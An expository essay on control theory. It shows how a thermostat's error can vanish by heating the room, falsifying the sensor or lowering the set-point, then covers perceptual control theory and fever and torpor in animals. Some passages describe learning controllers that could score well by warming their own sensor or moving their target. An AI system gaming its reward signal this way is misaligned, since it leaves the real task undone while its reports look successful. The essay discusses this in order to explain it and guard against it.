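# Three ways to remove a control error: changing the world, the sensor or the reference

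## A feedback loop and three ways to remove its error

A feedback controller is a device, or a process in a living body, that measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a desired value and acts on the difference. Household thermostats, cruise control in cars and the regulation of body temperature all work this way. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) traces descriptions of water-level regulators back more than 2,000 years, and steam-engine governors to the eighteenth century. Feedback is attractive because a designer does not have to foresee everything that could go wrong. Anything that pushes the quantity away from its desired value creates a difference, which the controller then acts to correct.

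The difference between the desired value and the measurement can vanish in three ways. On the world route, the quantity itself moves to where it should be. On the sensor route, the measurement changes while the quantity stays wrong. On the reference route, the desired value moves to meet the measurement. Designers usually intend only the world route, but all three count as success for a controller that works from the difference alone.

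### The heated room

The room's temperature is the controlled quantity, the thing in the world that the owner wants to keep at some value. A thermometer inside the thermostat produces a signal that represents this temperature, called the perception or reading. The dial supplies the reference, also called the set-point or target. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the reference to get the error, which drives the heater. A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes the room away from its target. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), a survey of the psychological theory that treats behaviour as the control of perceptions, gives the weather outside and the number of people in the room as examples.

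Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3*, a supplement to a physiology textbook, separates a thermostat into parts, including the sensor and the set-point. It counts the furnace and the air conditioner as effectors, the instruments that can change the controlled variable. Separating the parts matters because the sensor and the set-point can each go wrong while every other part works.

Three equations describe the room once it has settled:

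T = d + K·e

p = T + b

e = r − p

T is the true room temperature, and d is the temperature the room would have with no heating, which includes the effects of the weather and every other disturbance. K is the loop gain, the number of degrees of warming the heater delivers for each degree of error. In general, the loop gain is the product of every factor around the loop, including the sensor's, but here the sensor's reading rises one degree for each degree of temperature, so K is the full loop gain. The reading is p, the reference is r, and b is a false offset in the sensor, which is zero if the sensor is sound. The equations describe a thermostat whose heating grows in proportion to the error, although many household thermostats just switch the heater on and off.

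Putting the first two equations into the third gives e = r − b − d − K·e. Collecting the error on one side gives (1 + K)·e = r − b − d, and so

e = (r − b − d) / (1 + K).

Suppose the room would be 10 °C without heating, the dial is set to 20 °C, the gain is 99 and the sensor is accurate. The error settles at 10/(1 + 99) = 0.1 degrees. The heater supplies 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 degrees of warming, so the room settles at 19.9 °C. It never reaches 20 °C because this kind of heater produces heat only when there is an error.

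Feedback is worth having because it divides the error by one plus the gain. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, give the example of an electric heater that should bring a metal plate to 150 °F. Without a sensor, a heater calibrated for surroundings at 70 °F leaves the plate 5 degrees too cold when the surroundings are at 65 °F. With a sensor and a gain of 10, the plate ends up 0.45 degrees too cold, which is 5 divided by 11.

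### A false sensor and a lowered dial

If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, while the dial stays at 20 and the unheated room would still sit at 10, the error falls to (20 − 5 − 10)/100 = 0.05, half of what it was. The heater then supplies 4.95 degrees of warming and the room settles at 14.95. Repairing the sensor and turning the dial down to 15 gives the same error, (15 − 10)/100 = 0.05, and therefore the same heating and room temperature. The table compares these cases with a milder day and two extreme settings, all with a gain of 99.

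| Case | Dial (r) | Sensor offset (b) | Unheated room (d) | Error (e) | Heating (K·e) | Reading (p) | True room (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sensor, dial at 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Sensor reads 5 too high | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 19.95 | 14.95 |
| Dial turned down to 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 14.95 | 14.95 |
| Milder weather | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 19.95 | 19.95 |
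| Sensor reads 10 too high | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Dial turned down to 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The reference and the offset enter the error only as r − b, so a sensor that reads 5 degrees high affects the heater and the room in the same way as a target 5 degrees lower. Someone who watches only the error and the fuel bill cannot tell these two cases apart, or distinguish either from the milder day, which gives the same error and fuel bill in a room that really is warm.

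Bechhoefer derives the same result for loops that change over time, with sensor noise in place of a fixed offset. The output follows the control signal minus the noise, and the system has "no way to distinguish" the signal from the noise. Bechhoefer therefore separates the tracking error, which is the reference minus the true output, from the measured error, which the controller acts on. In the room with the false sensor, the tracking error is 5.05 degrees and the measured error is 0.05 degrees.

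Disturbing the loop, for example by opening a window, can't show whether a constant offset comes from the sensor or the dial. If the open window lowers d by 2 degrees, the error rises by 0.02 and the heating by 1.98, whether the sensor reads wrong or the dial is set too low. But a sensor whose reading is off by a percentage, rather than a fixed number of degrees, also changes the loop gain, which a careful enough test of the response could in principle detect.

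Raising the gain K does not help either, because the room temperature approaches r − b instead of r as K grows. It is 14.5 degrees at a gain of 9, 14.95 at 99 and 14.995 at 999. Bechhoefer describes the trade-off with two sensitivities, one to disturbances and one to sensor noise, that always add up to one, so reducing the effect of the weather lets more of the sensor's error through. Boyd lists this sensitivity to sensor error among the disadvantages of feedback, since a heater that uses no sensor is immune to it. A controller can filter out some kinds of error. The controller in Frank's (2018) worked example, in *Control Theory Tutorial*, rejects rapid flicker in the sensor, but a slow or steady bias still feeds back and leaves the true output away from the reference.

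A better control law does not distinguish the three cases either. Many industrial controllers add integral action, which means they also respond to the accumulated sum of past errors. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, give the argument that a stable loop of this kind must settle at exactly zero error, because the sum would keep growing if any error remained. In the heated room, integral action removes the last tenth of a degree of error. It also removes what little information the error carried, because the warm room, the room with the false sensor and the room with the lowered dial now all show an error of zero.

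Building engineers use the equivalence for convenience when they simulate faulty thermostats. EnergyPlus is the US Department of Energy's program for simulating whole buildings, and its *Introduction to HVAC Operational Faults Modeling* (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning) explains how to represent a thermostat that reads too high. The program leaves the simulated sensor unchanged and shifts the set-point by an "equal and opposite offset". *Modeling and Simulation of HVAC Faults in EnergyPlus* (Basarkar, Pang and colleagues, 2011) had already used this method, subtracting the sensor's offset from the schedule of set-points. The method is valid only because the building responds the same way to either change. It therefore applies, as the EnergyPlus document specifies, only when the reading is used solely for comparison with the set-point. If something else also uses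 the reading, such as an alarm, the two changes are no longer equivalent.

An inspector can tell them apart with information from outside the loop. In the room with the false sensor, the dial is at 20 and the display shows 19.95, but a second thermometer shows 14.95, which exposes the fault. In the room with the lowered dial, the second thermometer agrees with the display and the sensor passes its inspection, so only a record of the dial's earlier setting reveals the change. That record would not reveal a false sensor, so an inspector who wants to rule out both routes needs the thermometer and the record.

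Even then, a record shows only that the target moved, not whether it should have. The US Department of Energy advises households to turn the thermostat back by 7 to 10 °F for eight hours a day, while people sleep or are out, and estimates that this saves up to 10% a year on heating and cooling. Turning the thermostat back changes the reference, but it isn't a fault, because the owner chooses to have less heating for a while.

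### Why the false routes are cheap

The last two rows of the table are the troubling ones. If the sensor reads 10 degrees too high, or if the dial goes down to 10, the error is exactly zero and so is the heating. The room is at 10 °C. By the measure of error this beats the working loop, which settles at 0.1 in the same weather, and it beats it on fuel as well. (Push the offset or the dial further and the formula gives a negative error. A real heater just stays off.)

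The three methods require different kinds and amounts of effort. Holding the room at 19.9 degrees takes enough heat to keep it 9.9 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be, for as long as the cold lasts. Making the sensor read 10 degrees high takes a lamp next to the thermostat, which only has to warm the air around the sensor. Turning the dial takes a moment and only has to be done once. Any process that selects for a small error and little effort will select the lamp or the dial over the furnace, unless something else counts against them.

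Simulations give some idea of how much a thermostat error changes a building's energy use. In *Modeling and Simulation of Operational Faults of HVAC Systems Using EnergyPlus*, Zhang and Hong (2016) simulated a small office building in the climates of several US cities. Energy use fell by 9 to 32% when the thermostat read 1 °C too high and rose by 12 to 44% when it read 1 °C too low. These figures overstate the thermostat's own effect because the faulty temperature reading also disrupted the humidity control. The direction of the change also depends on the season, since a high reading saves fuel in winter by keeping people cold but wastes energy in summer by overcooling them. Still, one degree is a small error for a wall sensor. Basarkar and colleagues simulated offsets of only half a degree in a large office, along with clogged pipes, leaking dampers and fouled heating coils. The sensor offsets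 had the largest effect on energy use, though that ranking depends on how severe they made the other faults.

An energy manager who saw the winter heating bill drop 20% would have good reason to be pleased, and might not check whether the thermostat was miscalibrated.

### How the other routes open

An ordinary thermostat can reduce its error only through the heater, because its output is wired to nothing else. In the equations, the error affects T through the term K·e, but no term carries it into b or r, so the thermostat cannot warm its own sensor or turn its own dial, however large the error grows.

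Outside influences can still change the reference or the sensor's reading. A householder turns the dial, or a lamp or a patch of sunlight warms the sensor. The Department of Energy warns about "ghost readings" from poorly placed thermostats and recommends an interior wall away from sun, drafts, doorways and windows. An awkward installation can have a similar effect. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two computer controllers in a residential trial. They tracked the temperature of the air returning from the whole house but could act only by moving the set-point of a standard thermostat, which had its own coarser sensor. Nobody had tampered with the thermostat, but it controlled its local reading, which often reached the set-point early and shut the system off before the house as a whole was ready. Energy use was lower than the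 learned controller's designers had predicted.

A system can also remove its error without changing the world if its actions can alter its sensor or set-point. Such access is no longer unusual in buildings. The learned controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) operates the heating plant indirectly, by making small changes to the thermostat's set-point. If its designers had scored it on the gap between the set-point and the temperature reading, it could have earned a good score most quickly by moving the set-point to match the current reading. Instead, they scored it on electricity cost, comfort and strain on the equipment, and limited the set-point to a safe range. The controller therefore uses the set-point to influence the heating plant, but isn't scored on how closely the temperature matches it.

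Reach alone makes a false route possible, but a system takes it regularly when a planner or learner ranks outcomes by the error, or by a score computed from the reading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recasts the thermostat as such a learner. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within 2 degrees of a 70 °F target and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater at random, and over many trials it settles on heating when the room is cold. That policy is sensible, and because the learner controls only a heater switch, the world route is the only one it can take. If it could also turn on a lamp beside the sensor, and its reward were computed from the sensor's reading, the same trial and error could settle on the lamp. The learner needs no notion of cheating to do this, only a reward function (the rule that turns what a learning agent senses into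 the number it maximizes) based on the reading. Simulated robots already behave this way. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a learner whose simulated sensor fault added a bonus for hard contact with the ground did worse at its real task than one trained without the bonus.

### Three questions for any vanished error

An error can disappear because the world, the sensor or the reference changed, and you can't tell which from the error's value alone. You can mostly work it out by asking who makes the change, what judges the result, and what stops the change.

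A thermostat never lowers its own target or falsifies its own reading. Someone turns the dial to lower the target, and a lamp, the sun or a bad component makes the reading false. The cause is harder to identify in living things. An introduction to perceptual control theory from PCT Resources points out that the user of an artificial system sets the reference from outside, whereas nobody outside a living control system can get at it. The organism sets its own reference, so an animal or a person may lower a target by mistake, as an adaptation or after a change of mind.

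Whether a controller is rewarded for taking a false route depends on how its results are scored. A cold room with a warm sensor scores perfectly on error, and on the fuel bill it beats a room that is properly heated. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, met this problem while designing a learning controller for the cooling valves of hotels. They chose not to reward it for using less energy than its target, because a closed valve would then earn reward "while comfort collapses". They also adopted the rule "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch". A separate statistical baseline, which uses no signal from the controller, estimates what the building would have consumed without it, and they compare that estimate with metered energy. The rule is sound, but it has not been tested on a controller that operates the valves, because this one has so far run only in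 shadow mode, where the software logs its advice and never carries it out. The rule also covers only energy, and a meter on the chilled water cannot show whether the guests are comfortable.

The safeguards against a false route in the heated room work in different ways. The thermostat's wiring stops the device from acting on its own sensor or dial, but it doesn't protect the sensor from the householder's lamp. A clip on the set-point limits how far the target can fall but leaves the sensor exposed. A second thermometer prevents nothing, but it can reveal a false reading, which helps only if someone looks at it and can still turn the heating up.

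## Steering a cursor: perceptual control theory

You can read a thermostat's reference off its dial, but you can't read another person's reference directly. Psychologists who explained behaviour as responses to stimuli gave purposes no part in causing it. William Powers, an American control engineer, thought that an experimenter could measure a person's purpose from outside by disturbing whatever the person was trying to keep steady. He published the first version of his theory with two colleagues in 1960 and a full account in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* in 1973. The theory's main claim, summarized in the book's title, is that people and animals vary their actions, often without noticing, to keep certain perceptions at the values they want.

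### Handle, cursor and disturbance

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, sat a practised subject in front of a screen with a short bar of light on it, the cursor, which could move only up and down. The subject had to keep the cursor level with a row of dots by moving a handle. Meanwhile a computer generated a slowly wandering random number and added it to the handle's position, so that at every moment

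cursor = handle + disturbance.

The subject could neither see the disturbance nor feel it in the handle. It showed only in the cursor's position, already mixed with the effect of the subject's own hand. (Powers had used regular waves at first, and switched to random numbers after a critic suggested that subjects were memorizing them. The new sequence repeated only after 37,000 hours.)

The cursor typically strayed from its mark by about 2% of the full scale, and the handle's movements nearly mirrored the disturbance. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from 1 through 0 to −1 for exact opposites. The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above .99 in size, while the cursor's correlation with either of them was normally below .1 in size.

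In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) made the task harder by having the cursor follow a target that moved up and down at randomly changing speeds. If the person had let go of the handle, the cursor would have correlated perfectly with the disturbance and hardly at all with the target. Instead, it correlated .101 with the disturbance and .940 with the target. The handle correlated −.992 with the disturbance and only .294 with the cursor.

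These numbers seem backwards because the person can learn about the disturbance only by watching the cursor, yet the hand mirrors the disturbance almost perfectly and has little visible relation to the cursor. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the cursor stays at some value r, the handle must equal r minus the disturbance, so keeping the cursor steady produces a correlation near −1 between the handle and the disturbance.

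The weak link between cursor and handle comes from the way the hand responds. In Bourbon and Powers' model, the error sets the handle's speed:

rate of change of handle = k × (r − cursor).

The cursor's distance from r is therefore proportional to how fast the handle is moving, whatever the handle's position. Over a run in which the handle ends roughly where it started, a quantity has almost no correlation with its own rate of change. A loop of this kind will produce a correlation near zero even when the cursor is the only thing guiding the hand. (The .294 is higher because the handle and the cursor both partly follow the moving target.)

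Powers checked that subjects were guided by the cursor. He put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and connected a single handle to all of them. Subjects chose one cursor and held it still while the other three wandered. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended control, but covering the others made no difference.

### What the match with a model shows

Bourbon and Powers compared three models of how the person moved the handle. The stimulus-response model moved it in proportion to the target, the planning model repeated the average movement it had learned during practice, and the control model used the equation above. They fitted all three while the target moved regularly and nothing disturbed the cursor, then kept the settings fixed. All three did well under these conditions. When the target's speed became unpredictable, the planning model's correlation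 with the person's handle movements fell to .230. When the hidden disturbance also acted on the cursor, the stimulus-response model's correlation fell to .296, while the control model's was .996.

The test rules out models in which hand movements aren't adjusted according to their results. It is weaker evidence against richer theories of planning, because Bourbon and Powers built both rival models themselves and deliberately kept them simple. They grant that a planner would succeed if it kept comparing its plan with what it currently perceived and acted on the difference, but they would then call it a control system. The .996 is also high partly because anything that keeps the cursor on the target has to move the handle in nearly the same way.

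A more demanding test is whether the model reproduces the person's mistakes. In a run that Powers and colleagues report, the person's tracking error was 10% of the target's range, but the model's movements differed from the person's by only 3.6%, so the model must have reproduced some of those errors. This close match required a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and moving in the model. Without the delay, the difference grew to 6%. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017) found that a model fitted to one person's tracking simulates that person better than models fitted to other people.

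The subject sets the reference throughout. When Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor at "some other position", they picked one and kept the cursor there equally well. Richard Marken's online version of the task, *Nature of Control*, shows how this can mislead an observer. A player who keeps the cursor about 100 pixels from the target gets a large error score, which suggests poor control, but also a high stability score, which shows that control is good. The error exists only by the experimenter's standard. Powers remarks that the experimenter can do nothing about it except stop and persuade the subject to aim somewhere else.

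Watching someone's actions isn't enough to discover what they are controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) had people watch someone whose aim was to control the position of a knot joining two rubber bands. Most observers got the aim wrong. Perceptual control theorists instead push gently on whatever they suspect the person is controlling. If the push has its full effect, they have guessed wrong, but if the person's actions cancel it, they may have found the controlled quantity.

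### Imagination as a sensor route

A loop that doesn't control muscles directly works through lower loops. It sends them references, they act until their perceptions match, and copies of those perceptions return to the higher loop as its input. Powers proposed that the brain can instead route the reference signal straight back into the higher loop's own input, as though the lower loops had already produced the result. He called this the imagination mode. The lower loops receive nothing new, so nothing moves. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a doorway can rotate it in their mind this way without lifting it.

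A lamp beside a thermostat falsifies the reading by adding an offset to the true temperature. Imagination mode falsifies it more completely by setting the reading equal to the reference, so the error is zero regardless of the state of the world. This is useful because imagining a new arrangement of furniture takes less effort than moving the furniture. If the signal passes through a mental model of the world on its way back, a person can even imagine the sofa getting stuck.

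The imagining loop has no error to act on, so any limit on imagining has to come from outside it. Other loops, including the ones that keep a daydreamer upright in a chair, still take their input from the senses. The body's needs also set a limit, since imagining dinner doesn't raise a person's blood sugar. In Powers's theory, a bodily deficit that lasts long enough will eventually change the loops themselves.

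### Changing references as ordinary control

The theory treats changing the reference as a normal part of control, since a higher loop can act only by changing the references of lower ones. The idea came from spinal reflexes. A reflex like the knee jerk resists any change in its input, so it ought to oppose every voluntary movement of the leg. Powers proposed that the brain leaves the reflex running and changes its reference, and the reflex then moves the limb.

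Powers later added higher levels to this arrangement. He and his colleagues now propose eleven, from the intensity of a sensation to "system concepts" such as a person's idea of physics or of a family, though they call the levels tentative. *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, gives the example of writing a note to a friend. To control how the letters look on the page, the writer must keep changing the references for the positions of the arm, hand and fingers.

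A driver who enters fog, for example, lowers her target speed to stay as safe as she wants to be. Changing a reference can also compensate for a sensor's error. Powers mentions a helmsman who remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north and therefore keeps the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course. The heated room settled near r − b, the reference minus the sensor's offset. The helmsman in effect adds b to r, which puts the ship on the intended course.

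In these cases the new reference serves a higher loop, and someone could check whether that loop's error fell. A small error in the lower loop doesn't mean that it did. Powers and colleagues describe two higher loops sending one lower loop incompatible references, as when a person wants to be both firm and accommodating. The lower loop settles on a compromise value and matches it, so its own error can be small while the errors in both higher loops persist. Powers and colleagues trace much psychological distress to such conflicts. The therapy based on their theory directs the patient's attention to the higher level, where the incompatible goals come from.

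This check fails at the top of the hierarchy, because there is no higher loop whose error could justify a change. Powers thought people might inherit some of the highest references. For the rest, the theory relies on a cruder process.

### Reorganization

Reorganization is Powers's account of how control loops form and change, adapted from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Genes specify reference levels for certain bodily quantities, called intrinsic variables. When one of these variables stays away from its reference level, connections in the nervous system start to change at random, and they keep changing until some arrangement of loops happens to bring the variable back and hold it there.

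Cziko compares this with the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims roughly straight while it senses that it is getting closer, and otherwise tumbles and heads in a new random direction. It can reach food without locating it first because it spends more time on good headings than on bad ones. Cziko also imagines a rat that has learned to press a lever down for food, in an apparatus that is suddenly changed to deliver food only when the lever goes up. The rat goes hungry for a while but ends up pushing the lever upwards. A cruise control with its wiring reversed in the same way would instead open the throttle fully and leave it open.

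Reorganization makes random changes, which can affect any part of a control loop. In a passage that Cziko quotes, Powers writes that reorganizing a perceptual function leads to the signal "altering its meaning", and Cziko adds that reorganization can also reset references. Reorganization can therefore take either false route, changing the sensor or changing the reference. It has no built-in preference for changing the world, and it selects changes only by whether they reduce the intrinsic error.

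That test can favour a reading that is technically false. Powers and colleagues explain Pavlovian conditioning using an animal that shivers when sensors in its brain register a drop in core temperature. If cold air regularly reaches the skin a few seconds before the drop, reorganization may connect the skin's signal to the input of the temperature loop. Cold air then produces the signal for a drop that hasn't happened yet, so the animal shivers early and its core stays warm. The new connection survives because reorganization depends on the core temperature, not on the accuracy of the loop's reading.

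### From controlling perceptions to faking them

Agents that control their perceptions will fake them only if, as with the thermostat, some output can affect the sensor with less effort than it takes to change the world. In the tracking task, the handle offers no such shortcut. Shutting one's eyes doesn't help either, because a missing reading doesn't match the reference, as the cardboard strip showed. Taping a photograph of a centred cursor over the screen would be less work than tracking, but a subject would do it only if she wanted to see a centred cursor more than she wanted to do the task. In Powers's hierarchy, seeing the cursor centred is usually just a means to something else.

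Powers writes that to make an artificial controller useful, its designers must "protect the input from all other influences" besides the effect the user wants. Animals have no such designer. Powers argues that a living control system can be organized only around its own inputs, because they contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it. A single control loop in an animal therefore has no standard by which its reading is wrong.

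Beavers show how this can go wrong without any cheating. Powers and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether beavers control the sound of rushing water. The researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker near the animals, and the beavers piled mud on the speaker. That may have quietened the sound, but there was no leak to repair. In a river the sound often comes from a leak, so the same work would have kept the pond full. The researchers had separated the perception from the condition it normally goes with, and this did not depend on the beavers having an easier way to quieten the sound.

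Perceptual control theorists do not claim that perceptions are faithful copies of the world. *Living in the Loop* (2023), which introduces a recent handbook of the theory, aligns it with approaches including constructivism, which treats perception as something the mind builds. In the theorists' account, what happens to the body ties perception to reality. If an animal controls a perception that has nothing to do with food, it stays hungry and reorganization continues. Over generations, natural selection removes animals whose inherited loops control the wrong things.

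This answer is reasonable for hunger and cold, but it has gaps. Reorganization needs a detector of intrinsic error, which Powers and colleagues only hypothesize. If a drug acted on the detector, reorganization would stop while the deficit remained. A comforting belief about a distant country may never disturb any bodily variable, so the theory gives no reason to expect a correction.

### Evidence beyond tracking

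Since the theory began, critics have doubted how far the tracking results extend. Powers quotes a president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists who in 1960 dismissed the control model as an "inadequate description of certain restricted aspects of man's behavior". Bourbon and Powers reply that a theory which fails in the simplest case has no chance in a complicated one. That is a fair argument against their rivals, but it does not show that a theory which succeeds in the simple case will also succeed in complicated ones. Bourbon and Powers accept that a working model might need considerable revision.

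In a note reprinted with Bourbon and Powers' article, Powers recalls an experiment in which he and Marken secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor during a run. The person and the perceptual control model both lost control in the same accelerating way for about 0.4 seconds, after which only the person recovered. Powers and Marken then added a second loop that could reverse the first one's direction, and the model worked again. The theory deserves credit for being able to fail so clearly, though the second loop was a repair made after the fact.

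Some of the best evidence from beyond screen-based tasks concerns food. Powers and colleagues cite experiments in which rats got all their food by pressing a lever. The rats went on eating 20 to 25 grams a day as the presses needed for each gram rose from 20 to 1,000, which raised their daily total from about 450 presses to more than 20,000. Lowering their target intake would have taken far less work, but the rats did not do so over this range. A simple theory of reinforcement, in which reward strengthens the behaviour that earns it, predicts less pressing when each press earns less.

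That result supports control of food intake, but it isn't evidence for eleven levels or random rewiring. Powers and colleagues concede that their account of reorganization and reinforcement theory predict essentially the same events while an animal is first learning. *Living Control Systems*, a 2025 paper, applies the theory to honey bees.

The most active current dispute is about prediction. People follow a repeating target without the lag they show on an unpredictable one, which many researchers take as a sign that the brain models what comes next. Some perceptual control theorists reply that people may see a moving target slightly ahead of its true position, and that an ordinary feedback loop can then keep up with it. Among rival theories, active inference has the most in common with Powers's. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between the brain's predictions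 and its sensations. Parr, Ramstead and Friston argued in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (2025) that the two theories are largely compatible, but acknowledged that other contributors to the same journal issue disagree.

The difference matters when the error is removed by changing the reference. Powers keeps the perception and the reference as separate signals. In active inference, the reference for a movement is itself a prediction of the sensory signals the muscles will send once the limb has moved. The mismatch can disappear because the arm moves or because the brain revises the prediction to fit an arm that hasn't moved. Something has to stop the brain from always revising the prediction. Parr and colleagues note that the motor cortex has few cells in the layer that elsewhere seems to receive prediction errors from below. They take this as a sign that reflexes in the spinal cord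 and brainstem cancel most of the mismatch by moving the limb, so that little of it returns to revise the prediction.

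## Body temperature: fever, torpor and a warmed brain

Core temperature, the temperature deep inside the body, is one of the intrinsic variables in Powers's theory. It is a useful case because experimenters have changed the world, the sensor and the reference separately. They have put animals in cold rooms, warmed a small region of the brain, and changed the temperature the animal works to keep.

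### Shivering, sweating and finding a lamp

Mammals have temperature sensors in the skin, the internal organs and the nervous system. *Central control of body temperature* traces the signals from the skin through the spinal cord and the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, to the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. There they combine with signals about core temperature. The preoptic area adjusts shivering, the flow of warm blood through the skin, and heat production in brown fat. An overheated animal sweats or pants.

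Behaviour also changes body temperature, often using less energy. *Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals* lists huddling, nest-building, basking and curling into a ball. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Weiss and Laties (1961)* describes an experiment in which rats in a cold chamber learned to press a lever for short bursts of heat from an infrared lamp. This lamp is a world route because it warms the animal, unlike the lamp beside the thermostat, which warms only a sensor.

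### Warming the brain of a cold dog

In *Interaction of central and peripheral factors in physiological temperature regulation*, physiologists warmed the preoptic region of the brain and the area around it in awake dogs, and measured how much heat the dogs produced and lost. Core temperature fell by 0.8 to 1.0 °C whatever the room temperature. At neutral temperatures, the dogs cut their resting heat production by 30 to 40%. In the cold they stopped shivering, although they were already losing heat, and in the warm they panted hard and the blood vessels in their skin widened. When the warming stopped, the dogs shivered in response to their lowered core temperature. Warming the brain again stopped the shivering.

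The dogs' warmed sensor cells responded correctly to the tissue around them, but that tissue was no longer at the same temperature as the rest of the body. Cooling the same region has the opposite effect. Macmillan Learning's *Figure 29.13 The Hypothalamus Regulates Body Temperature* describes an experiment in which researchers ran water through fine steel tubes on either side of a ground squirrel's hypothalamus. Cold water raised the squirrel's metabolic rate and body temperature, and warm water lowered both.

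The false reading affects voluntary behaviour too. Teaching notes from Columbia University describe rats that had learned to press a button for cool air in a hot chamber. In a cool chamber, they pressed it only when experimenters warmed the front of the hypothalamus. Neuroscience News' *Brain Cells That Cool the Body* reports a similar experiment in mice, without heating. Scientists made warm-sensing brain cells respond to light, then switched them on through an optical fibre. The mice burned less fat for heat, their core temperature fell, and they moved to a colder part of the chamber.

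The experimenters changed the sensor in all these cases. An animal cannot ordinarily heat one small region deep in its brain while the rest of its body stays cold.

### Why a person at 38 degrees shivers

Fever changes the body's target temperature. When immune cells detect an infection, they release signals that cause cells lining the brain's blood vessels to make prostaglandin E2 (PGE2). PGE2 acts on EP3 receptors on certain neurons in the preoptic area. According to *Central regulation of brown adipose tissue thermogenesis and energy homeostasis*, these neurons normally inhibit other brain cells that drive heat production and narrow the skin's blood vessels. PGE2 appears to inhibit the EP3 neurons. Heat production then rises and less blood carries heat to the skin, so the body warms up.

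Suppose an infection raises the defended temperature, which the body's responses work to maintain, from 37 to 39 °C. At 38 °C the person is a degree hotter than usual but a degree below the new target. The error has the same sign and size as in a healthy person chilled to 36 °C, so the person shivers, feels cold and reaches for a blanket. When the infection clears and the target returns to 37 °C, a person still at 38 °C is too hot and starts to sweat.

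Kugelberg, Erkstam and colleagues (2026), in *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever*, tested which of the four known PGE2 receptors fever depends on. They injected mice with a bacterial substance that causes inflammation, using catheters because handling alone can raise a mouse's temperature. Mice lacking any one of the receptors other than EP3 had normal fevers, though one of these receptors was deleted only in the nervous system. Mice without EP3 had no fever and immediately became colder. Kugelberg and colleagues infer that inflammation also triggers heat loss, which EP3 signalling normally overrides. The difference between the groups was stark, although none had more than nine mice.

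### The desert iguanas

Lizards produce little heat of their own, so a lizard whose target temperature rises has to go somewhere warmer. *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (1974) reports that the desert iguana keeps itself close to 38.5 °C when it can move between warmer and cooler places. After an injection of the bacterium *Aeromonas hydrophila*, it develops a fever of about 2 °C. PBS describes a demonstration by the physiologist Matthew Kluger in which 12 of 13 infected iguanas sought out sunlamps and survived, while the one that did not seek warmth died.

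That result leaves open whether the warmth saved the lizards or whether only the healthier ones could reach the lamps. In *Fever and survival* (1975), researchers infected lizards with live bacteria and kept them in surroundings at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, so the lizards could not choose their own temperature. Warmer lizards survived significantly more often, so the warmth itself improved survival.

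The next experiment, *Fever* (1976), used sodium salicylate, a fever-reducing drug related to aspirin. Twelve lizards received identical doses of bacteria and a nontoxic dose of the drug. Five still warmed up by at least 0.6 degrees and survived the week, but the other seven developed no fever and died within three days. This experiment alone is weaker evidence, because all twelve lizards got the drug and the dying ones may have been too ill to seek heat. Together with the fixed-temperature experiment, though, it shows how removing an error by changing the reference could be harmful. Once the drug has returned a lizard's target temperature to normal, the lizard has no error to correct at 38.5 °C, so it stays at that temperature while still infected.

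Fever isn't always the best response. Giacometti, Servino and colleagues (2026), in *When cold-bloods heat up*, combined 47 studies of amphibians and reptiles and found that behavioural fever is widespread but strongest in species from places where the temperature varies a lot. Bacteria provoked larger temperature increases than fungi or viruses did. *Experimental evidence for behavioural cooling as a response to virus infection* describes tadpoles that moved to cooler water when infected with a virus that multiplies well in warmth. The most heavily infected chose the coolest water. Even so, infected tadpoles that could choose their temperature carried more virus than those kept in uniformly cool water.

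### Q neurons and a lower target

Laboratory mice don't hibernate, but a hungry mouse can enter daily torpor, a state of low metabolism that lasts less than a day. In *A discrete neuronal circuit induces a hibernation-like state in rodents* (2020), Takahashi, Sunagawa and colleagues produced a longer and deeper state by activating cells in the hypothalamus that they named Q ("quiescence-inducing") neurons. They used a virus to give these cells an artificial receptor, then injected a drug that acts on it. In a room at 20 °C, one injection kept the mice below 30 °C for more than two days. Their oxygen use took about a week to return to normal, but they recovered without help, and the team found no tissue damage and no difference from other mice in behavioural tests.

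A cold, motionless mouse might just have a broken regulator. To find out, Takahashi and colleagues disturbed the mice with room temperatures from 8 to 32 °C and measured body temperature and oxygen use, which indicates heat production. Their model assumes that a resting mouse makes heat in proportion to its error and loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room:

heat made = H × (T_R − T_B)

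heat lost = G × (T_B − T_A)

T_R is the reference temperature, T_B is the body's temperature and T_A is the room's. H is the strength of the response to error, and G is how easily heat escapes. On a graph of heat production against body temperature, the points should fall on a line that slopes down with steepness H and reaches zero at T_R.

The estimated reference fell from about 36 °C to between 27 and 29 °C. G barely changed, but H fell by about 95%. In a settled mouse heat made equals heat lost, which gives

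T_R − T_B = (T_R − T_A) / (1 + H/G).

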